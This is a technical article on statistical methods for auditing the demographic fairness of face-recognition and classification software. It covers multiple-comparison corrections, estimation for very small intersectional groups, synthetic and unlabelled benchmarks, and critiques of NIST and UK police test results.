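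In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) consider it worse to wrongly assure people that software treats a group adequately than to raise a false alarm. They therefore limit the chance of even one error for assurances and use Benjamini–Hochberg for alarms, as does *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). Cherian and Candès show that Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid for overlapping groups, such as "women" and "women over 70", when each score is either right or wrong and the tester compares every group with a known target.

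The stricter standard is hard to meet with small samples. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, their method gave an assurance for only 14.5% of the subgroups that qualified for one when there were 100 test items, and for 71% when there were 1,600.

### One margin for overlapping categories

In face verification, a tester also has to allow for several comparisons of the same person. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, do this with a bootstrap that produces one margin of error for all categories:

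1. Calculate the false non-match rate overall and for each category of race, gender and age.
2. Draw people at random with replacement, keeping each person's categories and results together, and recalculate each category's rate.
3. Record the largest difference between a category's new rate and its original one.
4. Repeat many times and take a high percentile of these largest differences as the margin.

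A category is "statistically different" if its rate is more than this margin away from the overall rate. Because the bootstrap records the largest difference in each round, the margin accounts for the number of categories. It also accounts for their overlap, which a Bonferroni correction does not.

Schuckers and colleagues simulated three attributes with 3, 4 and 6 categories, an overall error rate of 2.5% and 10 comparisons per person. These are the 95th percentiles of the largest difference:

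| Categories tested together | 400 people | 1,200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 6 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| All 13 | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |

Testing all 13 categories requires barely more margin than testing the 6 smallest. The size of the smallest categories matters more here than the number of comparisons.

When the margin was based on ratios, with 6 categories and 400 people, a category's error rate could be 290 times the average before it counted as different. Each category had about 17 expected errors, but the errors clustered in certain people, so some bootstrap samples had none. With 1,200 people, the threshold fell to 2.5 times the average.

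The real data came from 13,160 people in MORPH-II, a set of police mugshots. The overall false non-match rate was 2.96%, at a very loose threshold that accepted 10% of different-person pairs. The margin was 0.94 points, so rates between 2.02% and 3.90% counted as normal. The rates for White people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) were above this range. Schuckers and colleagues set the margin at the 97.5th percentile of absolute differences, which makes it slightly wider than a 95% range requires. Absolute differences already cover both directions, so the 95th percentile would be enough, but the conclusions would be the same.

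The rates for the three age bands, from 2.42% to 3.47%, were all within the common range. The normal range was 2.54% to 3.19% when calculated with a ratio margin for age alone, at 90% confidence. People aged 17 to 30 were above that range, and those over 45 were below it. A tester who chose between these analyses after seeing the results could decide whether to report an age gap, so Schuckers and colleagues say testers have to choose the analysis beforehand.

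Noise in the smallest groups widens a single margin used for all groups, which can hide real gaps in the large ones. Cherian and Candès instead scale the margin to each group's size. In one simulation with 1,600 items, 74% of the groups that deserved an assurance received one, up from 38% with a single margin.

The MORPH-II analysis also tests race, gender and age as separate attributes, with 7 categories in total, rather than testing their 12 combinations. It would miss a failure confined to White women over 45, for example. A tester could treat the 12 combinations as categories of one attribute, but the smaller groups would need a wider margin.

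### Searching for hidden groups: CIFA

Adding conditions such as lighting and blur to the demographic attributes multiplies the number of groups again. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) do this in *CIFA* to look for failures that comparing demographic groups alone would miss. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to classify gender on each of three datasets. On FairFace and UTKFace, they crossed demographic attributes with three levels of lighting and three of image quality. On CelebA, they used labels such as blur, eyeglasses and make-up. FairFace's seven races, nine age bands and nine combinations of lighting and quality make 567 groups possible.

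Aslam and colleagues exclude groups below a minimum size, but they give neither the minimum nor the number of groups left. They also report no confidence intervals and make no correction for multiple comparisons. Their largest gap was on UTKFace, where ResNet-50 scored 92.3% overall and 65.9% on its worst group. On FairFace, it scored 92.8% overall and 71.7% on its worst group. The smallest groups that could produce these worst scores are 44 images with 29 correct on UTKFace and 46 images with 33 correct on FairFace. At those sizes, the 95% Wilson intervals would be 51% to 78% and 57% to 83%, with no adjustment for the search having selected the worst groups.

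The FairFace result could easily come from poor image quality and chance. ResNet-50 was right on 83.4% of all low-quality FairFace pictures. If its accuracy on those pictures were the same for every demographic group, the lowest accuracy among 20 to 50 groups of 46 images each would average 70% to 73%. The measured 71.7% falls in that range, so it is no evidence that poor quality hurts some demographic groups more than others, the kind of failure CIFA is meant to find.

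Luck is a less convincing explanation for UTKFace. Its worst condition was bright lighting, at 86.6% accuracy. If 50 groups of 44 images all had that true accuracy, at least one would score 65.9% or lower only about 2% of the time. Age could explain the low score. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested a UTKFace-trained gender classifier on photographs from outside the dataset, it classified only 65% of children under 10 correctly. Aslam and colleagues do not name their worst groups or report the worst accuracy for purely demographic groups, so we can't tell from their results whether the problem was hidden.

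They then retrained the networks with six methods intended to help groups with low accuracy, and repeated the audit. Across the 36 retrained models, the worst group's accuracy rose in 20 cases, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 6. All six methods raised it for ResNet-50 on UTKFace, where it had started lowest. Effective methods would produce that pattern, but so would regression towards the mean after an unlucky first training run. Each model was trained only once, so we can't tell how much the worst group's accuracy varies with the random seed alone.

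Some of the improvements amount to correct answers on a few more photographs. On FairFace, training ResNet-50 on altered copies of the images raised the worst group score from 71.7% to 74.3%. The new score fits 26 correct answers out of 35 but is impossible for the original worst group, which had 46 images, so a different group had become the worst. On UTKFace, a method that concentrates on the groups with the highest training loss narrowed ResNet-50's gap by 9.8 points. About 3 of those points came from a fall in overall accuracy, and the rest would fit three more correct answers in a group of 44.

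### Confirming a finding on fresh images

Searching many groups is still worthwhile, because a tester who checks only a few obvious ones may never look at the group that fails. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish between screening, where missing a real problem is worse than a false alarm, and certifying a violation, where a false accusation is worse. Both start from a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. With the settings in their simulations, when a group's gap exactly equals the tolerance, their more sensitive screening test flags the group 12.6% of the time in large samples, and their certification test flags it 5% of the time. They warn against treating a screening alert as proof of a violation.

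Researchers can check an alert by testing the group again on images they did not use in the search. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one part to flag suspicious groups and the other to test them. The correction then has to cover only the flagged groups.

This can save many images. If one of 126 groups has a true accuracy of 80% and the others have 90%, a tester using a Bonferroni correction for 125 comparisons needs about 307 images of that group for an 80% chance of finding it, even with a very large reference group. Since nobody knows in advance which group it is, all 126 need that many, or about 38,700 images in total.

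Alternatively, the tester could screen all the groups with 100 images each and then collect about 187 new images for each of the five worst, using about 13,500 images in total. The failing group would be among the five worst about 86% of the time, and the second test would then detect it 80% of the time, so the overall chance of detecting it is 68%. The second test must use only the new images, because chance errors on the old ones helped to select the groups and would bias the result.

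Fresh images from the same source show only whether the gap was luck, not whether the people or the photographs caused it.

Splitting existing data is not practical for the smallest groups. FairFace has 22 training images of Middle Eastern women over 70, so an even split would leave 11 to search for failures and 11 to test them. Confirming a failure in that group would require new photographs.

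## Estimating accuracy for very small groups

Many intersectional groups have between 5 and 50 images. FairFace has 22 training images of Middle Eastern women over 70, and the median group in FHIBE's finest division has nine images. A tester can report such a group's own result with a wide margin of error, estimate its accuracy partly from related groups, use unlabelled images, generate artificial faces, or collect more real ones. Merging the group with a neighbouring one gives a larger sample, but the tester is then measuring accuracy for the combined group.

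### Testing the group on its own images

The simplest approach uses only the group's own images, so it can detect only large gaps. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that changes its method when counts are low. The test compares how often software gives a favourable decision to people in the group and to everyone else, not how accurate the software is.

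The tester counts favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, an ordinary Wald interval for the difference is good enough. Otherwise the tester computes a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior, an assumption about how plausible each possible rate was before anyone saw the data. Ferrara and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible:

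1. Add 1 to each of the four counts.
2. Draw many sets of four probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts. Sets that fit the counts well come up more often.
3. For each set, subtract the favourable rate outside the group from the rate inside it.
4. Take the middle 95% of these differences as the interval, and report a difference between the groups if the interval excludes zero.

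Ferrara and colleagues tried this on software that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The table gives 95% intervals, in percentage points, for the difference between a group's rate of high-income predictions and everyone else's.

| People in the group | Wald | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
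| 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With two people, the Wald interval is far too narrow because both got the same prediction, and so is a bootstrap interval. The exact count at which to switch methods matters little. Across all groups and 20 random splits of the data, the test gave 1,159 differences when the switch was at 1 and 1,097 when it was at 30, and the number barely changed for switch points above 10.

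Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how small a group can be before the test can no longer detect a disadvantage. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of 10 only when at least 6 of the group's decisions are unfavourable. If the overall rate is 50%, the group must have 9 unfavourable decisions. At 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any group of fewer than 35 people, even if every decision about them is unfavourable.

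To test accuracy, the tester counts correct and wrong answers instead of favourable and unfavourable decisions. Ferrara and colleagues show that the method works for any measure based on such counts, although their experiments cover only decision rates and true positive rates. A group needs about 300 images to have 30 errors at 90% accuracy, and 3,000 at 99%. No group in FairFace's training split has that many, so almost every intersectional group would get the Bayesian interval. For 20 correct answers out of 22, that interval is 72.0% to 97.2%, nearly the same as the Wilson interval.

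The flat prior suits accurate software badly, because it treats 10% accuracy as no less plausible than 90%. This makes small groups look slightly worse than they are. An exact binomial test avoids the prior. It calculates how often a group would have at least this many errors if its accuracy were the same as everyone else's, and reports a deficit if the answer is below 2.5%. Here are the three methods for a group of 22 images when accuracy on a very large comparison group is 90%:

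| Method | Errors needed to report a deficit | Chance of a false alarm (true accuracy 90%) | Chance of detection (true accuracy 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7 | 0.4% | 13% |
| Exact binomial | 6 | 1.8% | 27% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 5 | 6.2% | 46% |

The Bayesian test detects more real deficits than the exact test, partly because it reports deficits more readily, which also causes more false alarms. For software with 99% accuracy, it reports a deficit after a single error in 22 images, so it would raise a false alarm 20% of the time for a group of that size with no deficit. The exact test is safer for very accurate software.

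All three tests will usually find nothing in a small group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to interpret that result. An optimist assumes that software is good enough until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist assumes that it isn't until the data show that it is. The optimist reports the lowest of the groups' upper confidence limits for accuracy, and the pessimist reports the lowest of their lower limits.

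Suppose the software is right on 20 of 22 older women and 2,675 of 2,972 younger ones. With the limits that Himmelreich and colleagues use, the optimistic estimate is 90.9%, based entirely on the younger women, and the pessimistic estimate is 80.9%, based on the older ones. Testing ten times as many older women at the same accuracy would raise the pessimistic estimate to 87.7%. A vendor judged by the pessimistic estimate therefore has a reason to collect more images, while one judged by the optimistic estimate may prefer not to.

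Himmelreich and colleagues tested this worry on 18 datasets and found that even the optimist's figure tended to rise as they kept more of the critical group's data. But accuracy rose too, which can happen when extra data help train the model. Extra test images can't improve a finished product, so the incentive to avoid them remains. They calculated their confidence limits with the Wald formula, but a tester should use Wilson or exact limits instead.

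Both figures use the same standard for every group. Kearns and colleagues' approach multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, which makes estimation easier but almost removes small groups from the test. The 22 older women make up 0.025% of FairFace's training split, so even an accuracy of zero would give a weighted gap of at most 0.025 points. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people such tests are supposed to protect.

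### Partial pooling

Software that is right on 90% of faces in general probably isn't right on only 10% of older women. Partial pooling replaces the flat prior with a prediction from related groups, then combines it with the group's own result:

pooled estimate = *w* × own accuracy + (1 − *w*) × predicted accuracy

*w* = *n* / ( *n* + *σ*²/*τ*² )

Here *n* is the number of images in the group, *σ*² is the variance of a single image's score, which equals *p*(1−*p*), and *τ* is the typical distance between a group's true accuracy and its predicted accuracy. If related groups predict accuracy well, *τ* is small and the prediction gets most of the weight. As the group grows, the weight shifts to its own measured accuracy.

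Suppose the software is right on 16 of the 22 older women, or 72.7%, and the prediction from related groups is 90%. With *σ*² = 0.09 and *τ* = 5 points, *σ*²/*τ*² is 36. The group's own result gets a weight of 22/58, or 38%, and the pooled estimate is 83.4%. Its typical error is 3.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the group's own result. Using the prediction reduces the error as much as adding 36 images would.

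The result depends heavily on *τ*:

| *τ* | Value of the prediction in images | Weight on own result | Pooled estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 225 | 9% | 88.5% | 1.9 points |
| 5 points | 36 | 38% | 83.4% | 3.9 points |
| 10 points | 9 | 71% | 77.7% | 5.4 points |

The tester estimates *τ* from the variance of all the groups' measured accuracies around their predictions, using Lum and colleagues' correction for sampling error. With few groups, this estimate is unreliable and can be zero, in which case every group's estimated accuracy equals its prediction.

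Health researchers often pool groups in this way. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several methods on simulated data with 192 intersectional groups. With about 260 people per group, most methods were accurate. With about 26, separate estimates for each group were poor, and a partial-pooling model did best.

Pooling helps more when the prediction is better. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. The separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling them towards a common average barely reduced it. Also grouping similar tasks and using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly cut the error to 5.9 points, about what twice as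 many questions would achieve. For faces, a tester might similarly use the accuracy of older gender classifiers on a large collection of photographs of older women, which is probably a better guide than average accuracy on everyone.

### Structured regression

A small group's accuracy can also be predicted from its attributes. If software is 2 points less accurate on women than on men, and 6 points less accurate on people over 70 than on younger people, it is likely to have low accuracy on women over 70, even if the benchmark contains few of them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) models a group's accuracy as a baseline plus adjustments for each of its attributes, for its average characteristics, such as image quality, and for the specific combination of attributes.

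The last adjustment lets every group have its own accuracy, so without any restriction the model would simply reproduce the separate results. The lasso, a standard regression method, prevents this by penalising large adjustments. It chooses them to minimise

sum over groups of (predicted accuracy − measured accuracy)² / sampling variance + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of all adjustments)

Dividing by the sampling variance makes errors on large groups count more. With *λ* = 0, each group keeps its own result, and with a very large *λ*, all groups get the same weighted average. The tester picks a value in between by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

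The main experiment used hospital records of patients with diabetes and software that selected patients for extra care. Samples of 5,000 patients contained 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and Hispanic women aged 80 or over had only six. The true values came from the full set of 73,988 admissions. Structured regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler pooling methods, including the formula above, were about as accurate as structured regression.

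Confidence intervals improved less than the estimates themselves. Intervals from structured regression contained the true value about as often as they should, but were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing a standard interval by 20% would take 56% more data, so in the best case structured regression with 22 images gives an interval as narrow as the standard method gives with 34.

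The paper also uses an F-test to check for an interaction between race and gender, meaning that accuracy for Black women, for example, differs from what the results for Black people and for women would predict. The tester fits one model with separate adjustments for race and gender, and another that adds an adjustment for each combination. If the second model fits better by more than chance would explain, there is evidence of an interaction.

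A speech recognition experiment used 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. The interaction between race and gender was significant when every recording was treated as independent, but not when each speaker's recordings were averaged first. Race and gender each still mattered after averaging.

The F-test has other limits. In one simulation, performance depended only on patients' number of diagnoses, yet the test for an interaction between age and race was highly significant. The test also can't examine combinations of all three attributes in FairFace: race, age and gender. For the dataset's 126 groups, a model with adjustments for every pair of attributes has 78 coefficients, and the remaining 48 degrees of freedom are used to estimate the noise. Adding adjustments for every three-way combination would fit the 126 results perfectly and leave no degrees of freedom for that estimate. A failure confined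 to Middle Eastern women over 70 would therefore count as noise.

### The failures that pooling can hide

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide the failures an intersectional test is meant to find. Suppose true accuracy is 70% on the 22 older women, the prediction from related groups is 90%, and *τ* is 5 points. The pooled estimate will average 82.4%, and its 95% interval will extend only about 8 points in each direction, so the interval will usually exclude the true value. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* similarly notes that, in health data, estimates for groups with too few people move towards the overall average and provide little information about the group itself.

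In this example, pooling improves the estimate on average if the group's true accuracy is within 9.5 points of the prediction. If true accuracies follow a normal curve around their predictions, this is the case for about 94% of groups. Pooling makes the estimate worse on average for the other 6%, which include the groups with the most serious failures.

The usual reply is that scoring each group separately produces false failures. If a benchmark had 126 groups of 22 images, and the software were 90% accurate on all of them, about two groups would score 16 or fewer out of 22 by luck. Pooling would move those scores most of the way back to 90%. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* defends pooling for this reason, but accepts that real interactions may stay hidden in small samples. It also warns that a summary of 384 groups can hide a serious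 problem in one of them, so researchers should examine each group's interaction separately. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these models. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange between Lizotte and colleagues, who question what the models reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues, who defend them.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that Bayesian estimates, even when more accurate, don't support the same ethical evaluation as confidence intervals. This seems right for a claim about one group. A claim that software fails older women, or that it doesn't, should be based on photographs of older women. Pooled estimates are more useful for describing patterns across many groups and for planning the next test. Publishing a pooled estimate alongside one based only on the group's own photographs lets readers see how much a reassuring figure depends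 on data from other groups.

### Images without identity labels

Measuring the accuracy of face verification normally requires someone to record who is in each photograph. This is expensive, and people are bad at recognising strangers. *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition* (Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimates error rates for each group without these identity labels, but its method still requires knowing which group each face belongs to.

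Their method uses the similarity scores that the software gives to pairs of photographs. Same-person pairs mostly score high and different-person pairs mostly score low, so a chart of all the scores is a mixture of two overlapping humps:

share of pairs with score *s* = *π* × *p*₁(*s*) + (1 − *π*) × *p*₀(*s*)

Here *π* is the proportion of same-person pairs, *p*₁ is the distribution of their scores, and *p*₀ is the distribution of scores for different-person pairs. The tester fits all three to the unlabelled scores. The false non-match rate is the proportion of *p*₁ below the threshold, and the false match rate is the proportion of *p*₀ above it.

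Because verification errors are rare, estimates of the error rates depend on the tails of the score distributions. Normal curves fit these tails poorly, so Chouldechova and colleagues use curves with heavier tails and a different width on each side of the peak. They also narrow down *π* beforehand, since different-person pairs vastly outnumber same-person pairs.

They checked the method on two datasets whose identity labels they had set aside. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the estimated ranges contained the true error rates, and the estimates correctly showed that software trained without African faces performed worst on them. On the MORPH mugshots, the method overestimated false non-matches and underestimated false matches, and its ranges missed the true values. These estimation errors were similar for every group, so the estimates still correctly showed that the software did worse on women.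 The method is therefore better at identifying the groups on which software does worse than at showing that a group's error rate is below a legal limit.

The ranges may be narrow partly because the model treats pairs as independent, even when they share a person. For the same reason, it can't make up for a shortage of people, such as the 11 with Oceanian ancestry in FHIBE. The approach also doesn't work for gender classification in groups defined partly by gender, because the gender label used to assign a face to a group is also the correct answer.

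Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, start from names instead. They search the web for recent photographs of each named person, then use scores from several commercial services to identify that person's faces. They group matching faces into clusters, take the largest cluster to be the named person, and settle doubtful faces by a majority vote of the services.

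Knott and colleagues tested five services on a larger set of Olympic athletes and on 80 celebrities, with ten celebrities in each of eight groups, which is very few for measuring a group's error rate. The automatic labels agreed with human ones for 99.5% of the celebrity faces and 97.8% of the athletes' faces. The human labels, which served only as a check, took 200 hours. The method gave good estimates of large gaps, such as the higher error rates of Amazon and another service, Verigram, on Asian women among the celebrities, but was proportionally less accurate for small gaps. Patterns differed between the celebrities and the athletes, so Knott and colleagues suspect that the photographs explain many of the gaps.

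This method could help find older people whose names and ages are public, but it depends on the services already being accurate. It drops names when the services don't agree on a single identity, and Knott and colleagues found that it slightly underestimates error rates as a result. They advise against using it for very low-resolution images or photographs taken many years apart. If most services fail on the same older people's faces, the method may discard the errors it is meant to measure.

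### Synthetic faces

An image generator can produce thousands of faces for any group, so synthetic faces seem an obvious way to enlarge small groups. They also let the tester control the images. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) took 100 generated faces and altered each to look Black, White or East Asian, and male or female, changing as little else as possible. They then made 17 pictures of each of the resulting 600 imaginary people, varying pose, lighting, age and expression. Every group got the same variations, so differences in lighting can't explain a gap between groups.

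No record shows whether two generated pictures are of the same person, so Liang and colleagues asked nine people to judge each of 48,000 pairs and used their consensus as the correct answer. Three research models for face recognition all had their lowest error rates on White faces and higher rates on Black and East Asian faces. *GANDiff FR* (2025) similarly uses balanced synthetic faces, controlled conditions and human judgements.

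There is little evidence on whether synthetic faces reproduce the gaps found with real ones. The closest comparison comes from medicine. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, tested three skin-cancer classifiers on real and generated images and found similar patterns across sex, age and other attributes. For faces, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) reports that FairFace's classifier, which labels the gender of 97% of real faces correctly, performs consistently with that figure on images from eight generators. This is reassuring about average accuracy, but the gaps between groups could still differ from those on real faces.

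Results from training suggest that accuracy gaps may differ between synthetic and real faces. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reviews face-recognition models trained on real or synthetic faces and tested on Racial Faces in the Wild. Both kinds recognise White people best. Models trained on real faces do worst on Asian people, while those trained on synthetic faces tend to do worst on African people. One possible reason is that generated African faces are less varied or less realistic than others. The review concludes that testers must check synthetic benchmarks against real ones and that synthetic datasets for measuring bias still need research. A generator trained on few photographs of older Middle Eastern women may well produce poor images of them.

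More synthetic images can't correct such an error. If accuracy on a group's synthetic faces typically differs from accuracy on its real faces by *b*, even an unlimited number of synthetic images gives an estimate only about as accurate as one from *σ*²/*b*² real images. At 90% accuracy, that is 100 real images if *b* is 3 points and 14 if it is 8. A tester can measure *b* for groups with many real images and hope that it is similar for the others. The tester can't reliably check this in a small group, because with 22 real images, a synthetic result that is 8 points too high will usually be within the margin of error.

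Synthetic faces are more useful for finding the causes of accuracy gaps. If software does worse on a generated face when only the apparent age changes, age is a plausible cause of the gap, and the tester knows which real photographs to look for.

### When to collect more images

Partial pooling improves precision as much as adding *σ*²/*τ*² images to the group, so a builder can compare it with collecting those images. At 90% accuracy with *τ* = 5 points, 36 new photographs of different people would make the group's own result as precise as the pooled estimate, without using other groups' results. They would cost about $1,100 at FHIBE's average of $30 per usable image. If each person supplied six photographs and results for the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the builder would need 90 photographs of 15 people.

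When *τ* is 10 points, nine photographs are enough, so collecting is clearly better if groups differ a lot. When *τ* is 2 points, it takes 225, and pooling is the cheaper way to get a good estimate. The benefit of pooling also fades as the group grows. The table assumes *τ* = 5 points:

| Images in the group | Standard error of own result | Typical error of pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |
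| 22 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

Collecting more images is the only sound way to establish that a model fails on a particular group. If the comparison group is very large and has 90% accuracy, a test needs about 42 images from the small group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point deficit, and 126 for a 10-point deficit. The group of older women would need 20 or 104 more photographs, respectively. Bringing each of FairFace's 14 over-70 groups up to 126 images would take at least 922 more, which would cost about $28,000 at FHIBE's price per image.

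A builder who can't do that should start with the groups whose own results are furthest below their pooled estimates, measured in standard errors, because pooling would hide the most there if the low scores are real. The follow-up test should count only the new images, since the groups were chosen for their low scores on the old ones.

The new images also have to represent the group. Kawano and colleagues simulated biased sampling from users' ratings of chatbot replies, making replies that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others. The average rating stayed wrong as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

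## Reporting group results and judging official tests

A reader can check an accuracy gap only if the tester publishes the counts behind it. Facts that apply to every group can go above the results table:

- the software's version, the date of the test, and the threshold and why the tester chose it
- where the photographs came from, and who assigned the group labels
- any cap on the images per group or per person
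- the reasons for excluding people or images, and the number excluded from each group
- how the tester scored images on which an earlier step failed, such as undetected faces
- the interval method, and whether it allows for several images of one person
- the number of comparisons, including those the tester made but did not publish

Everything else belongs in the group's own row. Here is one for an invented test in which the software was also right on 2,675 of 2,972 women aged 20 to 29, and the tester had decided in advance to tolerate a gap of up to 5 points:

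| Group | People | Images | Correct | Accuracy (95% interval) | Gap to women aged 20–29 (95% interval) | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 70 labelled Middle Eastern | 22 | 22 | 20 | 90.9% (72.2% to 97.5%) | +0.9 points (−17.8 to +7.6) | Unknown |

The last column needs three possible answers. "Yes" means the group passed an equivalence test, "no" means the whole interval for the gap lies beyond 5 points, and anything else is "unknown". Many published tables use only "significant" and "not significant", and readers tend to read "not significant" as "equal".

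### NIST's tests

NIST uses photographs from US government records to test algorithms that developers submit. Its one-to-many test searches a gallery for the person in a photograph. Among searches for people who are not in the gallery, the false positive rate is the share that return a match.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs. The search photographs are 858,098 better-quality pictures, taken when people applied for visas or similar documents, and show 654,431 people. NIST divides everyone by sex and region of birth. These are the numbers of people in the gallery:

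| Region of birth | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 94,115 | 61,147 |
| South Asia | 63,412 | 64,094 |
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 12,163 |

Even NIST's smallest group is far larger than any group in researchers' benchmarks. But the margin of error for a group's false positive rate depends mainly on how many people in that group NIST searched for, and NIST's description of the search photographs gives only overall totals.

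The NIST test also omits whole populations. NIST has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth. It chose countries with many photographs and little recent migration between continents, which leaves out the Americas, most of the Middle East, East Africa and Oceania. Black Americans are represented only by people born in West Africa. The test excludes children and does not divide adults by age, so nobody can use it to judge how well software works on Middle Eastern women over 70.

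NIST's mugshot collection also had too few older people, so NIST ignored age when pairing faces for a 2019 test with 8.2 million images. The test had 1,954,864 same-person comparisons for Black men but 10,995 for Asian women. It used about 3 million different-person comparisons per group, but equal numbers of pairs do not give equal precision if one group's pairs come from far fewer people.

The current gaps vary widely between algorithms. In one of NIST's examples, the false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, it is about 19 times as high for West African women, and in a third, no group of women exceeds 3 times the Eastern European rate. NIST warns that these rates depend partly on how many people of each group are in the gallery, since more people means more chances of a false match. The gallery has 3.4 times as many East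 Asian women as Eastern European women, but only 0.38 times as many West African women. If false matches come mainly from the searched person's own group, dividing the ratios of 200 and 19 by these numbers gives about 60 and 50, so the two gaps are similar even though the published ratios differ by a factor of ten.

NIST's one-to-one test reports false match rates for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. The listed result columns include five measures of the spread between groups but no group sizes or margins of error. At the overall rate of 3 in 100,000, a group needs about 820 people to produce 10 expected false matches. If the best group's rate is a tenth of that, that group needs about 2,600 people. NIST's collections may well be large enough, but without the counts a reader can't check this for the oldest age group in each region. The false non-match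 columns compare only regions of birth, so a reader can't use them to detect a failure confined to older women from one region.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the leading algorithms changed order in the latest results, but differences between groups persisted.

The industry's usual reply is that large ratios can come from tiny error rates. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for White men. Both rates may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but a search through 10,000 photographs of people from the same group would produce about ten false matches for a Black woman and one for a White man. A report therefore has to give the rates as well as their ratio.

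### Checking the 9.9% figure for Black women

British police search custody photographs for people who resemble a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tests the software they use, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tests its intended replacement on the same people.

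The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. To measure false positives, it removed each person's picture from the database and ran 3,914 searches, almost ten per person. The table gives false positive rates, with standard errors in brackets, at thresholds where both algorithms made enough errors to compare.

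| Group | People | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Idemia, threshold 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% (2.6) | 9.1% (2.3) |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% (0.3) | 3.6% (1.1) |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% (0.9) | 5.9% (1.6) |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% (2.2) | 6.7% (2.2) |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% (0.1) | 3.2% (1.2) |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% (0.0) | 3.8% (1.3) |
| Everyone | 401 | 2.7% (0.5) | 5.0% (0.6) |

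The widely reported 9.9% is therefore correct, and its margin of error is sound. The 60 Black women account for roughly 590 searches, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points if the searches were independent. The laboratory's figure of 2.6 points is about twice that, so it evidently allows for the correlation between photographs of the same woman. The searches carry about as much information as 132 independent ones, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 5.9% to 16.2%.

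The gap between Black women and Black men is 9.5 points, or 3.6 standard errors. The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons and wrote that such methods "were not needed". Its significance tables for Cognitec contain 17 p-values, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. The gap between Black women and Black men would remain significant, but the overall gap between women and men (p = 0.025) and the software's higher recognition rate for White people than for Black people (p = 0.033) would not.

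The 9.9% means that when police search for a Black woman who is not in the database, there is about a 10% chance that at least one other person scores above 0.8. It does not mean that the software misidentifies one Black woman in ten. The people at risk are those whose custody photographs come up as candidates. The rate for Black women falls to 1.2% at a threshold of 0.85 and rises to 71.6% at 0.7. At 0.9, the test produced no false positives for anyone.

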